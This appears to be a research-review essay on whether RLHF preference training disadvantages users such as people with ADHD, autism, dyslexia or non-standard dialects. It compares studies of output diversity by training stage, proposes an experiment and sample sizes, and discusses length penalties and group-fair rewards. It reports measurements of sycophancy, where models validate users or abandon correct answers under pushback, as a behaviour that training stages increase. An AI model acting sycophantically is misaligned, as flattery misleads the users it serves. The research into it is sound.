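### Could RLHF leave out neurodivergent people?

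*Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft in the Netherlands, makes the most direct argument that preference-based training could produce response styles that systematically disadvantage some users. It uses adults with ADHD as its example and draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people struggle to make their experiences understood because society lacks the concepts to describe them.

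The argument is that RLHF developers collect judgements from a narrow group of people, who often have to choose between two answers even if both misrepresent someone's experience. The reward model may then give low scores to unusual ways of communicating, and optimisation may remove them from the model's output.

Mockaitytė makes a conceptual case based on published accounts of RLHF, and did not test a model, compare raters or measure how people with ADHD used the answers. In the data from Carik and colleagues, complaints about neurotypical bias made up 20% of the reported difficulties. The thesis incorrectly gives this figure as a share of all ADHD discussions on Reddit.

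The concern about who does the judging is still reasonable. OpenAI used 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Mockaitytė cites an estimate that 2–4% of adults have ADHD, so a random group of 40 would include about one person with ADHD on average. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would not give people with ADHD more influence over the result.

Suppose 4% of judges have ADHD and always choose the shorter answer, while the other 96% choose the longer one 55% of the time. The longer answer wins about 53% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher even though people with ADHD are represented in proportion to their numbers. This example only illustrates the risk, because nobody has shown that people with ADHD all prefer shorter answers.

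The claim about unusual expression needs more evidence. As with dialect, a reward model can score every answer to an unusual prompt lower without changing which answer scores highest. To find out whether RLHF excludes people with ADHD, researchers could ask people with and without ADHD to judge the same answers to the same prompts, then check which group's choices the reward model's scores match more closely. They could also compare how well each group uses answers from a model before and after its preference training.

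### Opposite needs within one diagnosis

A model that asks fewer questions might help some autistic users but not others. It would have suited most participants in the experiment that Carnegie Mellon University describes, as well as an autistic Reddit user who said their mind went blank when a chatbot asked about their life. But Hall and colleagues found that when job-seekers wrote vague or anxious messages, a careers chatbot gave generic advice without asking what they meant. Many of these job-seekers were also autistic, and a question might have helped them.

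People also differ in how much detail they want. One autistic person on Reddit valued ChatGPT for its detailed, kind and patient answers, while the participants in the workplace experiment wanted something quick and easy to digest. A person with ADHD used ChatGPT to summarise documents that were too long to concentrate on. Another praised a detailed plan for learning Python, with breaks and review days.

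Advice to act neurotypical raises the same conflict. One autistic person found ChatGPT helpful for professional emails because it supplied the unspoken rules that other people seemed to know. Refusing this help would take away something useful. But Carik and colleagues cite research linking frequent masking to depression, anxiety and burnout, so help with fitting in may also do harm. A diagnosis alone does not show whether someone wants to follow a convention, understand it or reject it.

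Learning each person's preferences would avoid some of these problems, but it is difficult even in simulations. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with four simulated users over 99 sessions each. Assistants with memory systems that searched past conversations did no better than assistants with no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but also applied preferences in the wrong situations. Even when the correct preference was available, the assistants often struggled to depart from their default behaviour.

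Making every answer shorter would not help everyone. It could help a blind person who has to listen to padding, or someone with ADHD who loses concentration. But it could remove the explanation that an autistic person finds reassuring, or pack the same facts into denser sentences that a person with dyslexia finds harder to read.

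## Separating a root cause from a side effect

A developer needs to know where a default style came from before trying to change it, because new preference data may have little effect on a style the model learned in pretraining. Most of the evidence on disadvantaged groups comes from finished models, and testing a finished model doesn't show which stage of training produced its style.

### Three causal roles

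Suppose an identifiable group does worse with an assistant than everyone else. Call the difference in comprehension, accuracy, effort or task success the disparity. Now imagine changing the preference training and keeping everything else about the model the same. Preference training could play one of three roles:

- It is a root cause if the disparity disappears.
- It is an amplifier if the disparity shrinks but some of it remains.
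- It is incidental if the disparity stays as it was.

Whether preference training is the root cause can differ from one disparity to another, even in the same model. It could be the root cause of long answers that tire slow readers but incidental to a weak grasp of Nigerian English. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy gaps between dialects opened mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so preference training seems to have widened those gaps slightly at most.

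This test can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. If the SFT examples are all long and the preference pairs also reward length, either could make answers long. Answers would stay long if a developer removed only the preference training or replaced only the SFT examples, so each would look incidental. The developer would have to change both to discover that together they are the whole cause.

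### The rival explanations

At least six other things could produce a style that suits some users badly:

- Pretraining text is mostly in standard language, and much of it assumes a reader who can see the screen.
- SFT examples have a style of their own, which a model can exaggerate. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), 27% of the teachers' comments in the essay-feedback training data contained questions, but 41.5% of the fine-tuned model's comments did.
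- Labels from model judges are part of preference training, but they are not human preferences. If a judge's taste for markdown causes the problem, better preference data could fix it, but the explanation that people reward markdown would be wrong.
- RLVR can change behaviour that its checks don't measure. In one test of Olmo 3 by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, agreement with users' opinions rose by 8.0 percentage points at SFT, 2.2 at DPO and 11.7 at RLVR.
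- System prompts can ask for headings or a friendly tone, and even the template that marks a conversation as a chat can alter the answers. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) separates the template from the training by giving a tuned model the same plain prompt as its base model, then adding the template.
- Product decisions determine the default personality, the settings that users can change and the filters that block some answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, points out that moderation filters can make a commercial model's answers more alike, on top of anything that training does.

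Several of these can operate at once.

### How much variety each stage removes

Some developers publish a version of their model from every stage of training. Three studies have used these versions to track output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They compared the answers' meanings using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

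| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (verifiable rewards only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of diversity in both Think and Instruct. But the developers built Instruct from Think's SFT checkpoint, which retained 38% of the original diversity, rather than directly from the base model. Diversity rose to 62% after they trained that checkpoint on examples from a wider range of sources, so the −38 in the table is the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery.

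DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points in Instruct (37%), but only 4 of the remaining 38 in Think (11%). Karouzos and colleagues think this is mainly because Think had little variety left to lose. The two were also trained on somewhat different preference pairs. A small loss at DPO is therefore weak evidence that preference training is harmless, because an earlier stage may already have removed the variety that DPO would have.

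RL-Zero's 93% does not isolate the effect of preference training either, because these models had neither SFT nor DPO. They were also much less useful, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's.

Part of the variety the other models lost was among wrong answers, and losing that leaves nobody worse off. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83.4% remained on a test of following instructions.

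### Sameness before preference training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the tendency towards similar answers begins even earlier, in pretraining. They sampled 50 answers from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured the average similarity between answers on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. After SFT, the averages were already between 0.71 and 0.81.

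The paper describes the later increases as modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu, DPO raised similarity from 0.706 to 0.802. This cut the remaining variety, measured as the distance from perfect similarity, by about a third, from 0.294 to 0.198. In the smaller Olmo 3, the same calculation gives 15%.

This comparison has no figure for the base models, because they don't reliably answer requests. Fortier and colleagues therefore tested them on a simpler task, completing a metaphor. Given "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base models produced varied images. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. These models had received no SFT or preference training, so they had apparently learned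 from pretraining text how a helpful assistant would finish the sentence.

Other topics converged less. The most common image for nostalgia appeared in only 16–31% of completions. Llama used the river metaphor 82% of the time when the researchers first showed it three well-known metaphors, but only 27% of the time when they showed it three less conventional ones. Pretraining seems to supply several common answers, and the context then makes one of them more or less likely.

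Fortier and colleagues also tested whether SFT could make a model favour a new image. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, which was enough to bring out a preferred image for most of the five topics they studied. Adding one example of the most common image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one implausible example, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

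They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. In their own results, though, the model learned the sandwich after seeing it five to seven times. Real SFT datasets contain millions of examples and may repeat a phrase or layout thousands of times, so they could well introduce habits that this small experiment could not.

A favourite metaphor is also closer to content than to response style. Fortier and colleagues noticed that the ideas in answers were already similar after SFT, but formatting such as bold text increased in later stages. That fits Lambert's example of Tülu 3, which wrote plain prose after SFT and numbered lists with bold labels after DPO. Preference training may affect presentation more than a measure of meaning can detect.

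### Why the studies disagree

Unlike Fortier and colleagues, Liu blames DPO. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, which was built from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The number of groups per question ranges from one, when all the answers are alike, to ten, when they all differ.

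The average number of groups fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages had almost the same effect. Liu attributes the loss to DPO because the share of questions with only one group rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. With 200 questions, those shares amount to zero, three and eight questions, and the five extra questions after DPO are weak evidence that DPO, and not SFT, is the cause.

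The same test on Tülu 3 gave averages of 9.46 for the base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 after both DPO and RLVR. Variety rose slightly after SFT, whereas Fortier and colleagues found that answers from an almost identical model became clearly more alike. The table shows how the methods differ.

| Study | Models | Prompts | What makes two answers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 | 15 kinds of task | Similar meaning |
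| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 | 100 open-ended requests | Similar meaning |
| Liu | Zephyr and Tülu 3 | 200 factual questions | Shared pairs of characters |

Two answers that express the same idea in different words count as alike by meaning but not by characters. Karouzos and colleagues saw the two measures diverge within a single model. On story prompts, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

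Answer length also affects how similar answers appear. When Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 to 200 tokens for another model, Qwen3 14B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% to 8%. If preference training makes answers longer, a character-based measure could miss some of the sameness that the training causes.

The models and their training data differ too. Zephyr's developers used one set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and Tülu's used a mixture with a correction for length. Model size can also change which training stage narrows the range of likely outputs more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, SFT reduced this range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

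No single training stage explains why answers are alike in every model. The studies are good evidence that preference training is not the only cause, but it may still amplify the similarity, by an amount that depends on how the model is trained.

### Agreement at each stage

Sycophancy is closer to response style than a choice of metaphor is. Yang and colleagues measured it at every training stage of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, using three tests. In the first, the user pushes back against a correct answer. In the second, the user states an opinion before asking for the model's view. In the third, the user asks for personal advice, and a sycophantic answer validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

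After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. SFT had much larger effects on personal advice, where scores rose 27 to 35 points from the base models. When users pushed back, all three models gave up correct answers less often after SFT than as base models. But SmolLM3 also had a stage between pretraining and SFT. Its rate fell to 24.5% during that stage, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%.

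These results do not fit easily with the earlier finding that sycophantic agreement in the smaller Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO. But the tests were different, and Yang and colleagues also found their most consistent effect in Olmo 3, with small increases after DPO on all three tests. Preference training probably makes this model more agreeable, but how much depends heavily on the kind of agreement.

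The preference pairs also favored sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a direction associated with sycophancy in each model's internal activity, and chosen answers lay further along it than rejected ones in all three model families. SFT data lay about as far along it on average and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples. The number of examples could explain why SFT had the larger effect, though this is a crude comparison because SFT and DPO use examples differently.

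In every study that attributes a behaviour to SFT, the behaviour may have originated in another model's preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from leading commercial models, which had already had preference training. A model that imitates a flattering assistant becomes flattering during SFT, even if the assistant learned to flatter from human raters. The model's own preference training would then be incidental, but an earlier model's could still be the root cause. Separating the two would require SFT examples from people, or from models that never had preference training.

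### Output diversity and fit to users

We could explain output diversity completely and still not know whether a model gives everyone the same style. Suppose a model always gives Ana 50-word answers and Ben 250-word answers, and those are the lengths they need. If Ana repeats her question 16 times, she gets 16 very similar replies, so the model has low output diversity even though it serves both users well. Another model might choose between 50 and 250 words at random for everybody. It has high output diversity, but it gives each person the wrong length half the time.

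The variation in length across all conversations has two parts:

total variance = average variance within one user's answers + variance between users' averages

All the variance is between users in the first model and within users in the second. The total variation is the same, with a standard deviation of 100 words, so no measure of overall variety could distinguish the models. The three studies of output diversity measured variation among answers to one prompt, without considering users. The hypothesis is about variation between users, and whether it goes in the direction each user needs.

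Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, come much closer to measuring fit. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in several other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They then checked whether a model's replies changed with the request:

convergence = (dialect in replies to dialect requests − dialect in replies to standard requests) / (the same difference between the requests)

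A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means everyone gets the same kind of English. The measure ignores phrases copied from the request.

In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, convergence to British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. The preference stage reduced convergence to informal language in all ten series of open models, and to British spelling in nine. This is good evidence that preference training can make a model's style more uniform across users than SFT alone does.

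For African American English, convergence was only 0.022 in the base model and close to zero after SFT, so preference training had almost nothing left to remove. The model could still produce the dialect, though. When Kou and colleagues asked for it, the replies contained its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default.

Kou and colleagues also looked for preferences that these uniform replies didn't reveal. They compared pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and measured how much DPO changed the probability of each. After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply was beforehand, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. However, they chose this analysis after the study had begun, and their preregistered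 analysis gave a clear result in only two series. SFT showed the same tendency, so it isn't specific to preference training.

Results from open models may not apply to the commercial assistants that most people use. When prompted in Nigerian Pidgin, the five commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested replied partly in Pidgin, with convergence between 0.116 and 0.502. No fully trained open model exceeded 0.046. The companies may have used different training data or given the chatbots different instructions.

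Convergence toward a user's way of writing doesn't measure benefit, since some users prefer standard English. A fall in variety may also affect some groups more than others. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) had models answer surveys as people from different countries and compared the spread of their answers with that of real respondents, where 1 means equally varied. The base model scored 1.21 for Western populations and 1.22 for non-Western ones. After SFT the scores were 0.81 and 0.43, and the gap persisted through DPO and RLVR. The simulated answers lost much more variety for non-Western populations, but this disparity isn't evidence that the model served those people worse.

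### An experiment that could decide

None of these comparisons between training stages involved people using the models. The versions compared also differ in several ways at once, since each new stage brings new data as well as a new method. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) calls its comparison of base and finished models "soft evidence" and proposes keeping pretraining fixed while varying the later training.

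A decisive experiment would apply that idea to preference data and add real users:

1. Start from one model after SFT and make three assistants. Leave the first as it is. Train the second on ordinary preference pairs. Train the third on the same number of pairs, chosen so that the winning and losing answers have similar length, formatting and tone.
2. Give all three the same system prompt and settings.
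3. Recruit equal numbers of people from two groups defined in advance, for instance people with and without dyslexia.
4. Assign each person to an assistant at random, without saying which one it is.
5. Set tasks with checkable outcomes, such as working out from a conversation when to take two medicines. Let people ask follow-up questions as they normally would.
6. Record what they understood, whether they succeeded, and how much time and how many messages they needed.

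Kou and colleagues have shown that the training half is feasible. They repeated DPO on a small Olmo 2 model, starting from the same SFT version each time and changing only the preference data. Adding up to 20,000 pairs that favoured African American English or Singlish had no clear effect on dialect features outside those pairs. With 60,000 added, a third of the data, convergence on those features rose in all four training runs, but the increase ranged from 0.023 to 0.090. The larger experiment would therefore need several training runs for each assistant, because one unusual run could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

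The quantity of interest is the difference between the groups in the effect of training. Suppose people's average scores on a comprehension test, out of 100, are as follows:

| | Without preference training | With ordinary preference training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Group B | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Gap | 5 | 14 | 9 |

Anyone testing only the finished assistant would see a 14-point gap. Preference training added 9 of those points to an existing gap of 5, so in this example it is an amplifier. It would be the root cause if the groups had scored equally without it, and incidental if the gap had been 14 points in both columns.

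The third assistant would help show which part of preference training matters. If the gap falls to about 5 points when style is balanced within the pairs, the reward for style is probably responsible. If it stays near 14, the cause is more likely something else the pairs reward, such as a particular kind of content.

An overall average would hide all of this. If the groups are the same size, average comprehension falls by half a point, which looks like no effect. If Group B makes up 10% of users, the average rises by 3.1 points, and the developer would reasonably report an improvement.

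Random assignment justifies the claim that training caused the 9-point difference, but researchers can't randomly assign dyslexia. Readers with and without dyslexia might also differ in age or schooling, and one of those differences could explain why training affected them differently. Even then, the result would show which group is worse off, which is enough to establish a systematic disadvantage.

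The researchers should also choose the scale of measurement in advance, because it can determine which group appears to benefit more. If one group's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 95%, the first gains more points, but the second cuts its errors by half and the first by only a fifth. The example in the table avoids this ambiguity because one group gains and the other loses.

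### How many people it would take

A difference between effects is harder to measure than an effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the standard errors for an experiment with N people, two equal groups and two treatments:

- for the overall effect, 2σ/√N
- for the difference between the groups' effects, 4σ/√N

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. The overall effect compares two halves of the sample, while the difference between effects compares four quarters, each with its own random error, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting a difference the same size as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people. Detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many, the figure in Gelman's title.

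Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would need about 155 people to detect an overall effect of 9 points. To detect the 9-point difference in the table, they would need about 620 people just to compare two of the assistants.

The number grows again if one group is small. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, give the variance of the estimated difference as:

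variance = 4σ² / (p(1 − p)N)

In this formula, p is the share of people in one of the groups. The experiment would need about 1,720 people if p is 10%, and about 4,000 if p is 4%, the upper estimate for ADHD among adults. Recruiting equal numbers from each group avoids the need for such a large sample, although the sample then no longer resembles the population.

Small experiments would be misleading whether or not their results were significant. With 155 people, researchers would miss a real 9-point difference about 70% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would be poor evidence that preference training is incidental. The smaller the chance of detecting a difference, the more a significant result tends to exaggerate it. In Gelman's example, where that chance is 10%, significant estimates average more than three times the true value.

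## Changing the training signal

If a reward for style puts some users at a disadvantage, changing the reward should reduce that disadvantage. The smallest change removes one bias from the shared reward. A larger change gives each group of users its own reward, and the largest tailors answers to each user. Most studies of these changes measure the model's answers or the scores of simulated users, so they show how far style can change but not whether the change helps people who were struggling.

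### Penalising length

The counterexamples and direction removal described earlier each try to make a reward model ignore one feature. Developers can also leave the reward model alone and subtract points for length during reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined what else such a penalty changes. They used this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

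λ sets the strength of the penalty. When it is 8, each extra token costs 0.08 points. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models discussed earlier, with four runs at each penalty. They then gave the trained models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model had to write an answer and state the probability that it was right.

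| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice scores held up. But with the strongest penalty, the models got 41% of the trivia questions right instead of 56%, and they stated slightly higher confidence. Their confidence also became less informative, with a right answer having a higher stated probability than a wrong one about 65% of the time, down from 72%. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

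Most of the damage was to accuracy, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as a trade of length for overconfidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy.

The experiment also had little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, though a 256-token limit may have restricted the increase. The strongest penalty therefore made answers shorter than the starting model's. The weaker penalty returned answers to nearly their original length, and the fall in trivia accuracy to 52% could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a strong reward for brevity can make a model less accurate, but weaker evidence that correcting a modest length bias does so. It used only one small model and one reward model, and the 41% figure is uncertain (95% interval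 29% to 52%).

### How one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlations between features of style. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add length, so a length penalty discourages them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score cautious answers lower, so under a length penalty a short, confident answer gains for both reasons. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that weakening one bias shifts the pressure of training onto a correlated feature. They did not check directly whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, so this part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

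The earlier formula for average length extends to this case. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution, removing a length bonus changes the ideal policy's average confidence as follows:

change in confidence = −(bonus per token × covariance of length and confidence) / β

The covariance is negative when the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident. With the earlier bonus of 0.01 points per token, β at 0.1 and a standard deviation in length of 40 tokens, removing the bonus shortens the average answer by 160 tokens. If confidence has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale and a correlation of −0.2 with length, the covariance is −80, and removing the bonus also raises average confidence by 8 points. If length and confidence are unrelated, removing the bonus shortens answers by the same amount but doesn't change average confidence.

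Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour flattery. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not clearly change how often models abandoned correct answers.

### What a fixed test cannot show

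Developers often check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues argue that they should look at the trained policy instead, and classify repairs by what happens to it:

| Change in true quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
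| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score calculated from a fixed test set can reliably tell a successful repair from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model. Every test score is identical because the reward model, repair and test set are the same, but each trained policy has a different outcome. This holds even if the test includes a perfect measure of each answer's quality. In the confidence example, the test fails because the covariance depends on the starting model's own answers, while the test set contains answers from another source.

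Fixed tests are still informative, though the proof rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models, in which the models' test accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the performance of policies trained on them.

They also surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none reported the evidence needed to confirm success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Another twelve showed that the policy's answers improved, but did not track enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. Missing evidence does not mean these repairs failed. Lamparth and colleagues retested direction removal, the method of Fein and colleagues, and found that it improved the selected answers for four of five reward models. The same two researchers led both papers,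 so this was not an independent check.

Their proposed remedy is to measure several features in answers that the trained policy writes:

1. Use the original reward and the repaired one to train the same starting model, or to pick the best of several answers from it.
2. Compare the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.
3. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.
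4. Report how much the repair changed the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings intact but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

If quality falls, developers can try weaker versions of the repair. An improvement with a weaker version means the full repair went too far. If no version helps, the feature probably carried useful information, as length does when an answer is long because it includes an important exception.

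This procedure can detect substitution only among the features developers measure. Nothing on the list shows whether a slow reader understood the answer, so developers worried about that would have to test it separately.

Substitution also makes it harder to tell whether preference training is the root cause. Suppose a developer penalises length and a gap in comprehension between two groups remains. Preference training might not be causing the gap, or the penalty might have replaced long answers with terse, overconfident ones that the disadvantaged group finds equally hard to use, in which case preference training would still be responsible.

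### Protecting the worst-off group

A shared reward with no spurious features can still favour the larger group, as in the earlier example where 60% of users slightly preferred a long answer and 40% strongly preferred a short one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling people's labels already applies a rule for weighing them against one another, although developers seldom state it. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces that rule with an explicit one. It learns a separate reward for each group and then trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

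π* = arg max over π of min over u of [ average r_u(x,y) − β × drift ]

Here u is a group, r_u is that group's reward, and the average covers prompts x and the answers y that policy π gives. Drift is the policy's distance from the starting model. "Min over u" picks the group with the lowest value, and "arg max over π" means the policy that makes this lowest value as high as possible.

In the 60/40 example, ordinary training with β at 0.1 left the larger group with almost 1.00 and the smaller group with 0.21. If we ignore the drift penalty, MaxMin gives the long answer 20% of the time, and both groups get 0.84. The smaller group gains about 0.63, while the larger group loses about 0.16.

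However, the objective does not depend on the groups' sizes. If the smaller group were 1% of users, MaxMin would choose the same policy, with an average value of 0.84, even though always giving the long answer would average 0.992. Some people would accept that reduction if the minority could not use the long answer at all, but few would if the minority merely disliked it.

MaxMin's result also depends on how developers put the groups' rewards on one scale. Preference pairs reveal only differences between scores, so adding a point to every score in one group's reward doesn't change the choices it predicts. If we add one point to the smaller group's scores in the example, that group no longer counts as worst off, and MaxMin gives everyone the long answer every time. Deciding who is worst off therefore requires information that comparisons do not contain, such as how well each group understands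 the answers.

MaxMin still produces one policy for everyone. In the example, people who need short answers get a long one a fifth of the time, and people who prefer long answers usually get a short one.

### Learning from a small minority

Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough data from each one. In one test of MaxMin by Mukherjee and colleagues, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. If a group contributes 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is trained on 100. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the model's error would be about ten times as large as if it were trained on all 10,000.

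SharedRep-RLHF reduces this problem by learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data:

r_u(x,y) = φ(x,y) · (B w_u)

φ(x,y) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. The matrix B turns it into a smaller set of shared traits, which could include correctness or brevity, and w_u contains the weight that group u puts on each trait. All the comparisons help to estimate B. The weights still depend on the group's own choices, so the method helps most when a minority cares about the same traits as everyone else in different proportions.

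Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue. In the review task, a small model continued reviews for two simulated groups. Both groups wanted brevity, and the minority also wanted a positive tone. In the mathematics task, a model solved problems, again for two simulated groups. Both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to elaborate, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score on reviews and mathematics.

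| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A MaxMin policy trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. With a 1% minority, SharedRep closed nearly half of the gap between MaxMin and this true-reward policy on reviews, and about 40% of it on mathematics. With a 10% minority, it closed 37% of the gap on reviews and 45% on mathematics.

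In mathematics, the advantage disappeared once the minority reached 15%, and MaxMin did better. MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, even though it had more data, so chance differences between training runs probably affected the results. The review task was designed so that both groups valued brevity, which suits a method that looks for shared traits. The main comparison leaves out ordinary RLHF, so it can't show how much either method improves on current practice.

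### A simulation with three tastes

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who disagreed only about style. Twenty preferred concise answers (20–35 words), 20 preferred detailed ones (60–90 words) and 20 preferred technical ones (40–60 words). The raters followed their assigned preference 80–85% of the time and made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts.

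A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. Three reward models, each trained on one cluster of comparisons formed without using the group labels, together predicted 67.9% correctly. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The single model did worse than a coin toss, but the design makes a poor result almost inevitable. If each pair contains two of the three kinds of answer, one group favours the first, another favours the second, and the third has no preference, so any fixed ranking will be right about half the time. The paper also calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so the experiment does not show that the preferences of large groups override those of small ones.

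Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a policy either. Their simulation confirms that one score cannot satisfy simulated users programmed to disagree, and that software can partly recover the groups from the users' choices. It provides no evidence about how many real users disagree this sharply, or whether any are worse off because of it.

### Who defines the groups

As Mukherjee and colleagues present them, MaxMin and SharedRep require developers to know which group each rater belongs to. Developers can ask people about traits such as age or disability, or use software to group people who make similar choices. Grouping by traits puts together people with opposite needs, such as autistic users who want a chatbot to ask more questions and those who want it to ask none. Grouping by choices avoids this, but it may produce groups that match no recognisable need, and it can miss people who rarely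 give feedback.

Group averages can also hide poor service to people who belong to two groups. Suppose an assistant scores 0.9 for dyslexic native speakers, 0.9 for second-language speakers without dyslexia, and 0.3 for dyslexic second-language speakers. If the three sets are the same size, dyslexic users average 0.6 and so do second-language speakers. If everyone else also gets 0.6, the groups MaxMin compares all have the same score, and none appears worse off. Developers could add a group for each combination of traits, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with hardly any data.

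Recent theory addresses part of this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how aggregation affects individual participants as well as groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) covers learning with overlapping groups and describes an earlier method that can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. But someone still has to notice the new group and collect those examples. Until then, a person outside every listed group has no influence on "the worst-off group", and improving answers for the listed groups could make that person's worse.

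### Adapting to the individual

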